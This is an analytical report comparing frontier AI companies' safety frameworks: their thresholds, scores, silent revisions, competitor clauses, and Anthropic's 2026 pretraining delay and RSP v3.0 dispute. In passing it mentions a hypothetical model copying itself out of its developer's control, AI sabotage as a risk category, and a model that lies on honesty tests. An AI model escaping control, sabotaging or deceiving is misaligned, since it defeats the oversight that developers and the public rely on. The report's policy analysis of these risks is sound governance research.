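A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report to the public, and companies have good reasons not to disclose how they protect their model weights. Some of the companies that scored zero on security also did little model development, so that commitment barely applied to them. Nor does a point prove that a commitment changed anything, since the company might have done the same without it. The study is therefore a better measure of how well the public can verify the commitments than of how well companies kept them. Public verifiability was poor, since even the top-scoring company lacked adequate public evidence for five of the 30 indicators.

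### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

In September 2026, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the improvement of AI capabilities so that work on the risks could keep up. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company had decided that the next generation needed better alignment and security than it could then provide. No incident had prompted the decision. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to safety projects.

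Anthropic's framework does not appear to have required any of this. The most relevant threshold in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is for automated research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automation. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on well-specified tasks, so the second condition looked close to being met.

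Even if Anthropic had crossed this threshold, its own plan did not include delaying training. The plan was to do ambitious security research, keep comprehensive logs of its AI development, assess the alignment of its models and publish a risk report with outside review. The policy recommends much stronger security for the whole industry at this threshold, but Anthropic commits to follow that recommendation only when it can be confident that other developers are doing the same. Amodei did not mention a threshold when he explained the delay.

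Karnofsky had predicted in February that no leading company would slow down significantly because of this sort of policy. The delay does not prove him wrong, because no rule required it. It is evidence of what Anthropic's leaders currently want, but they could reverse it. Amodei now wants the law to impose the kind of if-then commitment that Anthropic no longer makes on its own. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that he called for blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

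How much the company gave up is uncertain. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. One commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Nobody outside the company can rule this out without seeing the original schedule. But the transfer of staff is harder to explain as part of a normal cycle, and announcing an invented delay would have been risky for Anthropic eleven days after its shares began trading.

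Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that models the pace of AI development, estimated that the delay would postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. The estimate is small because Anthropic delayed one training run but continued its research.

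If the estimate is roughly right, the benefit of the delay depends almost entirely on what Anthropic does with the six weeks. Better protection for the weights could be valuable even if the next dangerous capability arrives at nearly the same time. Anthropic would also have given up less of its technical lead than six weeks implies, although it may still lose revenue if the next model reaches customers later. A few days is a tiny part of the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped pacing might provide.

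A second measure may have more effect. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland estimates that this would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's model and found a delay of 37 days before superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. The effect is limited because researchers would carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly weaker. Both estimates rest on one model of a process nobody has observed, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

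### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

The chemical industry has a longer record of companies writing their own safety rules. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. A few years later, the main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, launched Responsible Care, which required members to adopt codes of practice on matters such as pollution prevention and plant safety. In its first decade the programme had no outside verification and no real penalties for members that fell short.

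King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme worked. They compared toxic emissions from members' and non-members' facilities, using data from 1987 to 1996 on roughly 3,600 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies. They weighted emissions by how harmful the chemicals were and adjusted for each facility's size and industry.

Companies with worse emissions than their peers were more likely to join. After joining, members improved no faster than other companies, and some results suggested they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because some companies will benefit from the reputation of membership without doing the work.

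The comparison with AI is strongest on incentives. In both industries, companies wrote the rules under public suspicion and the threat of regulation, and for years nobody outside could punish a breach. But Responsible Care had well over a hundred members, many of them little known to the public, so a company could easily rely on the group's good name to avoid scrutiny. A handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, and each has its own framework and critics. The White House study also found no sign that the worst performers were the most eager to join. The Frontier Model Forum's members had the highest scores, though the scores depended on what the companies chose to publish. Several laws now attach penalties to some framework commitments, whereas Responsible Care's codes had none.

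King and Lenox also had a kind of evidence that does not yet exist for frontier AI. After Bhopal, Congress required American factories above a certain size to report their toxic emissions every year, whether or not they belonged to Responsible Care. The researchers could therefore compare members with non-members without relying on the association's own account.

AI companies largely decide which of their tests, disputes and delays become public, so the record can overstate or understate how much their commitments constrain them. A company has little reason to publicise that its staff quietly found arguments for setting a threshold aside. It may also not disclose that it cancelled a model for safety reasons, because doing so would reveal to rivals what it had been building. Cases such as the Opus 4 release can show that a commitment sometimes changes what a company does, and the xAI case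 can show that even a numerical limit may not, but they cannot establish how often either happens. To measure that, researchers would need something like the emissions data: a dated record from every developer of each model it tested, what it concluded about each threshold, and when the safeguards were in place.

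## What comparisons of the frameworks show about agreement

Companies decide how much of their conduct becomes public, but anyone can read their frameworks, and several groups of researchers have compared them. The frameworks have many of the same parts, but companies often fill them in differently.

### The shared parts

METR made the broadest comparison of the frameworks' form in December 2025, when it checked twelve companies' frameworks for nine elements. All twelve describe safeguards on deployment, some form of accountability and a way of updating the policy. Eleven describe protection for model weights. Nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting deployment, and eight give conditions for halting development.

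The elements that all the frameworks share could appear in almost any corporate safety policy. Thresholds and conditions for stopping, which distinguish the frameworks from other policies, are less common. By METR's count, Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA have no capability thresholds, although all three promised them when they signed the Seoul commitments. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered three frameworks that all had thresholds, so thresholds became less universal as more companies adopted frameworks.

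Such a count treats very different provisions as the same. Microsoft's verbal scale from low to critical and xAI's numerical scores on benchmarks both count as capability thresholds. The lists of dangers also overlap less than the shared headings suggest. Eleven of the twelve companies cover biological or chemical weapons, but only six list the automation of AI research. METR itself warns that each policy is a distinct approach to managing risk.

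*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta with international risk management standards. These include ISO 31000, which applies to any organisation, and standards for AI and medical devices. Committees write such standards through a formal consensus process, whereas each company approved its own framework without one.

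The memo found that the frameworks increasingly share a high-level structure but leave basic matters implicit. In the standards, risk depends on how bad an outcome would be and how likely it is, while a framework's threshold usually describes an ability. Readers have to guess how likely harm becomes once a model has that ability, and why the company drew the line there. Readers of the documents couldn't tell if two companies with the same threshold had very different ideas of how much danger is acceptable.

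The older standards have gaps too. They were not written for frontier AI, and ISO reviews its standards only every five years. Some companies provide for outside testing of models and for reporting serious incidents, which general risk standards rarely cover or do not address explicitly. These features probably came from within the field, through METR, rival companies or governments, rather than from the standards.

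### How SaferAI scored the contents

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the rater SaferAI, makes a more detailed comparison. It scores all twelve documents on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four areas, each worth a quarter of the total. A company scores 0% on a criterion if its framework has nothing on the subject and 100% if it meets the highest possible standard, with five fixed levels in between. A firm promise scores higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something.

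One criterion is whether the company describes, at least in words, the most risk it will accept in each area. Meta scored 75% because it listed the catastrophic outcomes it aimed to prevent. xAI scored 50% because it gave a figure for misuse (more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage) but nothing for loss of control. Google DeepMind scored 10% because it referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the phrase.

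Overall scores ran from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company matching the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%.

| Area | Highest-scoring company | Median | Best of all companies combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | OpenAI, 32% | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | OpenAI, 28% | 17% | 39% |
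| Treating risks | Anthropic, 41% | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | Anthropic, 49% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | Anthropic, 34% | 18% | 54% |

The gap between 34% and 54% reflects how scattered good practices are across companies. Cohere came last overall but had the best score for ranking risks by severity and likelihood. Amazon described its security measures in the most detail. Naver scored 90% for specifying how often it will test its models, second only to Anthropic, while most companies scored 10% or less. If companies had been systematically copying the best parts of each other's frameworks, the leader would be much closer to 54%.

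The scores have several limits, most of which Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. They scored only the frameworks, so a company with careful staff and a short document scores lower than one that breaks detailed promises. They checked whether a commitment was present but not whether it was any good, so a company could score well for a clearly defined threshold that is far too high to catch a dangerous model. The scores also involve judgement, although four researchers took part and published their reasons for all 780 decisions.

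Rankings depend heavily on what a rater decides to count. Stelling and colleagues scored Meta just above Google DeepMind, 21% to 20%, whereas AI Lab Watch, which also considers factors such as research and safety reports, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Third place in Stelling and colleagues' ranking went to G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, whose framework the rater, SaferAI, had helped to write, as they disclose. Their score for Anthropic applies to version 2.2 of its framework, which the company has since replaced.

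The scores' most important limit as evidence of agreement is that they measure how close each company comes to a standard, not how similar the companies are. Anthropic and OpenAI are one point apart overall, yet Anthropic is 14 points ahead on governance and OpenAI is ahead in both areas on finding and analysing risks. SaferAI's results are also not fully independent of the Oxford memo's. Three of the memo's authors worked at SaferAI, and one of them, Siméon Campos, also worked on the scoring, so it is unsurprising that both identify unexplained thresholds as a weakness.

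### One model under three frameworks

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the exact cyberattack thresholds of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. A hypothetical model illustrates how far they differ. It can break into the network of an ordinary, well-run company from start to finish without human guidance, but it cannot find new flaws in strongly protected systems, such as those that run a power grid.

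Under OpenAI's framework, this model reaches the High threshold, which covers "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets". OpenAI must therefore secure the model and have safeguards against misuse before releasing it. The model does not reach the Critical threshold, which would require it to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets.

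Google's threshold concerns harm and not skill. A model reaches it by giving attackers enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. To decide, Google's staff need to know more than what the model can do. Anterola and colleagues express the expected harm from one type of attack as

N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average damage from a success. The model's contribution is the difference between this figure with AI and the figure without it.

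In an invented example, a model raises the success rate of attacks from 2% to 10%, and each successful attack costs the victim $1 million. With 1,000 attempts a year, the extra harm is $80 million. With 100,000 attempts, it is $8 billion. The model is equally capable in both cases, but Google might reasonably decide that only the second is severe. A model that OpenAI rates as High could therefore fall below Google's threshold.

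Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, so a model's skill at them does not trigger any requirements under it. Version 2.2 listed cyberattacks as a possible danger but left the threshold and safeguards undecided, and version 3.0 dropped the category. Anthropic still tests for the ability. A model with this skill might meet the policy's threshold for misaligned AI, which addresses a different concern, but only if Anthropic relied on the model heavily and it could plausibly carry out sabotage.

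Which framework is stricter can depend on the model being assessed. Suppose a second model cannot carry out an attack alone but makes human hackers ten times as productive. It could easily reach Google's threshold, since the extra harm might be enormous. It is less clear whether it would reach OpenAI's High threshold. The online commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises that threshold because AI might greatly strengthen human attackers before it automates their work. OpenAI could answer that a model can meet the threshold without automating attacks if it removes existing bottlenecks to larger operations, but its framework does not define a bottleneck.

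Anterola and colleagues used version 3.0 of Google's framework in their comparison. Google has since issued version 3.1, which keeps the wording of the cyber threshold but raises the recommended security for models that reach it. Its new tier of "tracked" levels does not cover cyberattacks. Anthropic had not restored a cyber threshold by version 3.4 of its framework in July 2026.

The cyber tiers in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements, largely repeat the High and Critical thresholds in its Preparedness Framework. But the tier that corresponds to High also requires "substantial capability uplift to small organizations". The Preparedness Framework has no such condition about who benefits, so OpenAI could classify the same model differently under the two documents.

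OpenAI's recent models show how these differences matter in practice. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, reports that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. The company paused internal work with the model wherever that work did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company had paused reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August. OpenAI attributed the slowdown partly to the Hugging Face incident, so the threshold was not the only cause. Google would have judged such a model against its single cyber level, and Anthropic would have had no cyber threshold to apply.

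Anthropic, the company without a cyber threshold, had the most capable model in tests reported by Anterola and colleagues. The tests used a simulated company network in which an attack takes 32 steps. No model completed the whole attack before 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did so in two of ten attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in six of ten. Anthropic can still restrict a model for reasons outside its framework, but it has stated no trigger that outsiders could hold it to.

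The three companies are closer on other dangers, though they rarely use the same measure. The table uses the latest versions.

| Danger | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or otherwise removes limits on their scale | Adds expected harm at severe scale | No threshold |
| Known biological weapons | Gives meaningful help to people with basic relevant training, compared with the tools of 2021 | Helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm at severe scale, compared with no generative AI | Gives significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds |
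| Automated AI research | Produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Makes AI progress substantially faster than historical rates | Doubles the rate of AI progress, for reasons that plausibly include automation |

On automated research, all three companies look at the speed of progress, and Anterola and colleagues think one shared measure could cover them. But Anthropic's threshold is a doubling and OpenAI's is a fivefold increase, so a company could pass Anthropic's long before OpenAI's. Both companies also have other thresholds for this danger.

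For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues propose that any model which can complete the simulated attack should trigger stronger safeguards, whichever company built it. The test has a fixed computing budget, because models get further when they can work for longer. To prevent one lucky run from deciding the result, they require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. This does not work as written, because with the method they chose, a single success in any number of attempts puts the lower end above zero. Setting a minimum rate would easily fix this, but they wanted to avoid having to defend a particular number, a difficulty that helps explain why companies leave thresholds vague.

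### What almost every framework leaves out

The frameworks also have similar gaps. SaferAI gave none of the twelve companies more than 10% for having a process to discover kinds of danger that are not already on the company's list. Google's current framework commits the company to keep assessing whether other areas of risk exist, but does not describe how. A company can follow its framework fully and still miss a danger that nobody thought to test for.

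No company states what probability of disaster it would accept. OpenAI defines severe harm by the scale of deaths and damage, but does not specify whether it would accept a one-in-ten chance of such harm or only a one-in-a-million chance. Companies may lack the evidence to estimate these probabilities. They also have good reason not to publish a limit, since an "acceptable" chance of mass death would be hard to defend in court or in the press.

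Several companies judge their own risk partly by what rivals do. Stelling and colleagues found such clauses at OpenAI and Anthropic and warned that they could lower standards across the industry. Similarly, when Google assesses misuse, it may now consider whether other public models are equally capable and have weaker protections, because its own model would then add less risk. This reasoning can be correct for one release, but if every company relies on it, each can cite another's weak safeguards as a reason to weaken its own.

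All twelve companies also scored zero on whether they promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. This is consistent with the rights to veto or redact that METR accepted in 2026. The score does not measure how companies behave. Anthropic published criticism it could have blocked, although no framework obliged it to.

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, identifies another omission. The frameworks are mostly about preventing harm and contain little about how companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and governments would act together if prevention failed. In one of Mengesha's examples, a model copies itself out of a company's control but fails to improve itself further. Nobody has agreed who would declare an emergency in that case or what a cloud provider would do if it found the copy.

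Mengesha attributes the gap to incentives. Everyone would benefit from a coordinated response, but the companies that slow down or keep staff on standby would bear most of the burden. A precise plan also removes a company's freedom to decide later. Experiments on climate cooperation suggest that when people do not know where a catastrophic threshold lies, they contribute too little to avoid it, even if they all want to. AI companies also do not know which capability level would be disastrous.

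As a remedy, Mengesha proposes a public registry. An authority would describe possible emergencies, and each organisation would file a dated plan for responding to them. The authority could then look for gaps and conflicts between plans before an emergency happened. The proposal draws on nuclear safety, where governments share a scale for classifying incidents, and on public health, where they have a duty to report disease outbreaks. Nobody has tested such a registry for AI, and companies might file plans too vague to be useful. Mengesha suggests penalties for failing to act on a plan, but a government would have to be willing to enforce them.

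The omission is partial. OpenAI has an internal plan for responding to incidents and reporting them to authorities, and Google aims to inform governments if a model poses a serious risk that the company has not controlled. But each plan covers only one company, and the companies have no shared plan even though they agree that they depend on each other. Google states that its safeguards protect society only if all relevant developers have similar ones, and Anthropic gives the same problem as a reason for no longer promising to act alone.

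### Automated comparison

Reading twelve long documents closely is slow, and having AI models measure their similarity could be faster. *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani, 2026), a study done at the Japan AI Safety Institute, tested this approach on ten documents from governments and other institutions, none of them a company framework. Five language models compared the British AI Security Institute's research agenda with each of the other nine documents on 15 topics and scored the similarity from 0 to 5.

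The result depended substantially on which model made the comparison. Three human experts scored two of the pairs, and their scores were close to one another. The models' scores differed from the experts' by between one and two points on average, a large error on a five-point scale.

The test probably understates the problem. All five models worked from relevant passages that one model had selected and sorted by topic, and their results might have varied more if each had done this itself. The experts also worked from the extracted passages and the models' summaries, which may have made their scores more alike. However, none of the five models was among the strongest available in late 2026, and stronger ones may come closer to expert judgement.

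The scoring rule has a problem that a better model would not solve. Two documents score zero on a topic if one of them doesn't cover it, the same as if their contents are mostly different. Anthropic's lack of a cyber threshold would then look like disagreement with OpenAI, although Anthropic may agree about the danger and have chosen to handle it elsewhere. A single similarity score for two frameworks is therefore poor evidence of whether they agree.

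### Imitation or a young field

Two explanations are plausible for why the frameworks share an outline but set different thresholds. Companies may have copied a format that governments and the public had come to expect, as in the isomorphism DiMaggio and Powell described, and then filled it in as they liked. Or they may have settled on an outline but still be working out the details of a new and difficult problem.

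The second explanation is convincing for the technical parts. Even a company that combined the best existing practices would score only 39% for analysing and evaluating risk, which suggests that nobody yet knows how to do it well. Companies wrote their cyber thresholds before any model could complete the simulated attack, so they had little to calibrate them against. The industry is also still developing shared methods. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published its first report on applying the frameworks to one kind of risk, *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks*, in February 2026. In August OpenAI acknowledged that it needed a broader approach than its current framework.

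Inexperience is a much weaker excuse for the gaps in governance. The best existing governance practice would score 75%, but the median company scored 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a senior executive responsible for risk was also zero. Other industries have had such arrangements for decades, and a company can adopt them without any new science. But it would give up some freedom to decide for itself, which explains the omissions better than the youth of the field does.

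Imitation is also only a partial explanation, since it accounts for the frameworks' outline and some phrases but little of their substance. OpenAI and Anthropic use nearly the same phrase for the novice whom a model might help to make a biological weapon, which suggests borrowing or a common source. But OpenAI and Google measure that help against different baselines, and the cyber thresholds differ in kind. If the companies had copied each other's thresholds, the thresholds would match more closely.

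The comparison by Anterola and colleagues suggests that companies did not reach their thresholds by judging the evidence, because they agree more where the evidence is weaker. For cyberattacks, the researchers had repeatable tests and estimates of worldwide damage, and could propose a specific threshold. For biological weapons, they found too little public evidence to support any number. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic have similar thresholds for biological weapons, while on cyberattacks one company has two thresholds and the other has none.

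This pattern is hard to reconcile with a consensus built on published evidence. However, three companies and a few dangers are a small sample, and the companies may hold private evidence on biological weapons that would justify their similar wording. If a lack of good tests is the main obstacle to precise, shared cyber thresholds, the companies' thresholds should become more precise and more alike as the tests improve.

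## What comparisons of successive versions show

Some companies have revised their thresholds to be less precise, whereas companies learning to set better thresholds should make them more precise. Google DeepMind used to define a dangerous speed-up of AI research as progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" from the rates of 2020 to 2024. In September 2025 it announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels, but the new definition dropped the figure and the dates and referred only to "historical rates".

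In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) gives this as one example of a wider pattern and measures how often companies' accounts of their revisions leave out what changed.

### How Zhu counted the changes

Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the public versions of all twelve companies' frameworks and the companies' explanations of each revision. Seven companies had published more than one version, for a total of 19 revisions. For twelve of these revisions, Zhu traced 710 commitments from one version to the next.

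Here, a commitment is any statement in which a company takes on a practice, whether the verb is "must" or "may". A change is material if it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who has to act, how strong the obligation is, what the company will disclose, or what follows from a test result. Rewording does not count. Dropping an item from a list introduced by "including" counts because that list sets the scope, but dropping an item introduced by "for example" does not.

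Zhu then asked what someone would learn from the company's explanation alone. A change is announced if that reader would know the commitment had changed and in which direction. It is partly announced if the explanation mentions the commitment, or the type of commitment, without the direction or substance. Otherwise it is silent. This gives two rates:

strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes

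lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Anthropic made 86 material changes when it replaced version 2.2 of its policy with version 3.0. It announced 28 of them, partly announced 31 and did not announce 27. The strict rate, which counts partly announced changes as unannounced, is 67% (58 of 86), and the lenient rate, which counts only the 27 unannounced changes, is 31%.

Anthropic announced some of the changes, including the end of its promise to pause. Version 2.2 had required a full risk assessment after a fourfold rise in "effective compute", a measure of the resources behind a model. Anthropic explained its new reporting schedule but did not mention that it had removed the compute trigger. It also dropped, without announcing it, a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

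### What the count found

The table covers the eight traced revisions for which the company published some explanation. "Weakened" includes commitments that the company removed, or moved to another document or a non-binding section.

| Revision | Weakened | Strengthened | Added | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 (October 2024) | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
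| OpenAI beta to 2 (April 2025) | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 (September 2025) | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 edition (February 2026) | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 (February 2026) | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 (April 2026) | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 (April 2026) | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
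| Naver 2024 edition to 2.0 (July 2026) | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |

Of the material changes in these revisions, 64% were silent on the strict reading and 30% on the lenient one. xAI made the other four traced revisions and published no explanation for any of them. In the last, in June 2026, it removed its rule against deploying a model that lied at least half the time on an honesty test. xAI had said this limit did not apply to its coding model.

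Including xAI's revisions, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. That figure excludes 173 new commitments. If each new commitment counted as a strengthening, weakenings would make up just under half of all material changes. But new commitments do not necessarily make up for lost ones, since a company could add ten reporting duties and drop one promise to stop.

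OpenAI announced its revised framework in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), promising a sharper focus on specific risks and "stronger requirements" for minimising them. Zhu compared the revision with the previous version and counted 30 weakenings and two strengthenings. OpenAI had previously said it would continue to give outside researchers and governments access to its models, but the new version left outside evaluation to the company's discretion. This was one of the weakenings that OpenAI did not mention in the new version's twelve-item changelog.

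Companies were also less open about loosening their commitments than about tightening them. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient reading, the figures were 33% and 30%. So companies mentioned the areas they had loosened about as often as those they had tightened, but were less likely to make the direction of the change clear.

Zhu considers two explanations for what changelogs leave out. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, described how specialisation can prevent anyone in an organisation from seeing the whole picture. The staff who write a changelog may likewise record the themes they had in mind and overlook many individual commitments. That would leave gaps in changelogs, but not especially where commitments were weakened. Zhu thinks decoupling better explains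 a tendency to omit weakenings in particular, since an organisation that wants approval has reason to advertise what it adds. The lenient figures suggest a mild form of this tendency, closer to vagueness than concealment, and Zhu draws no conclusion about intent.

Longer explanations were not much more informative. By Zhu's count, Anthropic used more than 14,000 words to explain version 3.0. Companies that listed more separate changes tended to have lower strict rates, though eight revisions are too few to be sure. The clearest record is a redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its eight revisions, but not for version 3.0, the larger of the two Anthropic revisions that Zhu traced. Zhu checked one redlined revision and found five material changes. The redline marked all five, but the summaries Anthropic published with it fully identified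 only three.

Companies replaced nine files without changing the version number, mostly to fix typos and links. But in March 2025 Meta narrowed the scope of its framework this way, deleting the words that had covered models matching, but not exceeding, the most capable ones.

### How far to trust the figures

Zhu was the only human who coded the changes. Claude models, made by one of the companies in the study, did the first round of coding and all the checks on it. Zhu wrote the rules, knew the hypothesis and settled the disputed cases. Agreement among the models is therefore evidence that they apply Zhu's rules in similar ways, but it isn't evidence that another person would read the documents as Zhu did.

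The models' ratings agreed well with Zhu's on whether a commitment had become weaker or stronger, but less well on whether the company had announced the change. On the second question, two further Claude models scored 0.59 and 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Both scores are below the 0.667 that researchers usually require for even tentative conclusions. Most of these disagreements were over whether a change was announced or partly announced.

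The lenient rate also fell from 53% to 30% after a late correction, in which Zhu re-examined 249 disputed cases and moved many from silent to partly announced. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. It is safer to say that most changes were hard to identify from the companies' explanations than to rely on the 30% figure.

The comparison between weakenings and strengthenings is also fragile. Half of the eight revisions had four or fewer strengthenings, and changes within one revision are not independent. Under Zhu's rules, a commitment that became stronger in one way and weaker in another counted as weaker. Leaving these cases out only lowers the share of weakenings from 75% to 70%.

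The rates also treat every material change equally, so dropping a promise to pause counts as much as meeting less often to discuss the framework. Nobody has made the same measurement for safety standards in other industries, so it is unclear whether 64% is unusually high.

### Competitor clauses

A company with a competitor clause can relax its safeguards without revising its framework. METR's original 2023 proposal allowed this, provided the developer admitted that its scaling was no longer safe.

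Under Anthropic's first policy, according to GovAI, the company might loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was likely. The second version, in October 2024, set a much weaker condition. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. It would then also make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate.

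OpenAI added a clause about rivals' releases to its framework in April 2025. Its earlier framework had ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would now consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had released a similar one, although the clause sets conditions. Five months later, Google DeepMind allowed comparisons with competitors' models to inform its deployment decisions.

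Under these clauses, one company relaxing its safeguards can lead others to do the same. Suppose company A releases a model that will help with dangerous biology. Company B has a clause like OpenAI's, so it lowers its safeguards, though it keeps them stricter than A's. Company C judges its own model by how much danger it adds to what is already available. With A's and B's models on the market, C's model seems to add very little, so C relaxes its safeguards too. Each decision may be reasonable, yet the public ends up with three weakly protected models instead of one. If A later repairs its safeguards, this reasoning does not require B and C to restore theirs.

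The argument for such clauses is strongest for misuse. Someone who wants help with a weapon will use whichever model is easiest to exploit, so strict filters on the other models may prevent little harm. The argument is much weaker for a model that might escape its developer's control, because a rival's uncontrolled model doesn't make that model any safer.

OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than the rival it is responding to slows the decline in standards but does not prevent it. A company that has no framework and has made no promises could also set the lowest standard.

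Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which includes an appendix of commitments related to competitors, reverses the usual arrangement. Under the old policy, the company started with demanding safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not have similar ones. Now it starts with more modest safeguards and raises them if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. If it is clearly ahead with a highly capable model, it promises to delay development as needed to contain catastrophic risk, but only while it believes the lead is significant. It also promises to try to match a rival's more effective safeguard if it can do so at a similar cost. That promise could spread improvements the way competitor clauses spread relaxations.

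### The dispute over Anthropic's version 3.0

GovAI's analysis and Zhu's comparison of the texts identify the main changes in the February 2026 policy.

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | A public commitment not to train or deploy them without adequate safeguards | No general promise to pause |
| Security against state-backed thieves | Expected at higher capability levels | Recommended for the whole industry |
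| Automated research | First threshold at a model that can do an entry-level researcher's job | One threshold, at two years of 2018–2024 progress in a single year |
| Other dangers | Radiological and nuclear weapons included; cyberattacks under assessment | All three removed; sabotage by AI models added |
| Reporting | Assessments tied to individual models | A Risk Report every three to six months, including some internal models |
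| Future safety work | Broad standards for later levels, largely undefined | A public roadmap of specific but non-binding goals |

Anthropic kept the biological weapons safeguards it had introduced in 2025. It also added a rule that if it goes ahead with a model partly because rivals' models are just as risky, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report justifying that decision.

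Anthropic said that a single company might be unable to meet the old policy's higher levels. RAND describes its top level of security, meant to stop the most capable governments, as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would go against the policy's purpose.

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it more forcefully in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He had come to believe that public goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable, and compared this to a runner who goes faster when trying for a personal best than for a world record. The old policy based its goals on what would make the risk low, whether or not anyone could achieve them. He also expected Risk Reports to be more honest if admitting a high risk no longer required the company to stop.

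He considered keeping the old text until Anthropic needed to use its competitor clause, but decided against it because staff would have had two incompatible plans in the meantime. He also doubted that using the clause would alarm anyone, because the evidence of danger was so ambiguous. He expected other companies to learn only that they could scrap such commitments as soon as keeping them became inconvenient.

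Critics mainly accused Anthropic of breaking a promise. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. In 2023 Evan Hubinger had publicly rebuked a critic who doubted this, and described the conditions for pausing as very clear. Hubinger later replied that he had said only what the conditions were, not that they would never change. Habryka agreed that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but thought the company should still be held accountable for making the promise.

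Whether Anthropic broke its word is therefore a separate question from whether the new policy is better. On the first question, the early text favours the critics. The first version said "we commit to pause" scaling if the company could not meet its own safety procedures, with an exception only for extreme emergencies. Anthropic reserved the right to revise the policy, but a reader in 2023 could reasonably take it as binding, and Karnofsky accepts that the company was responsible for that impression.

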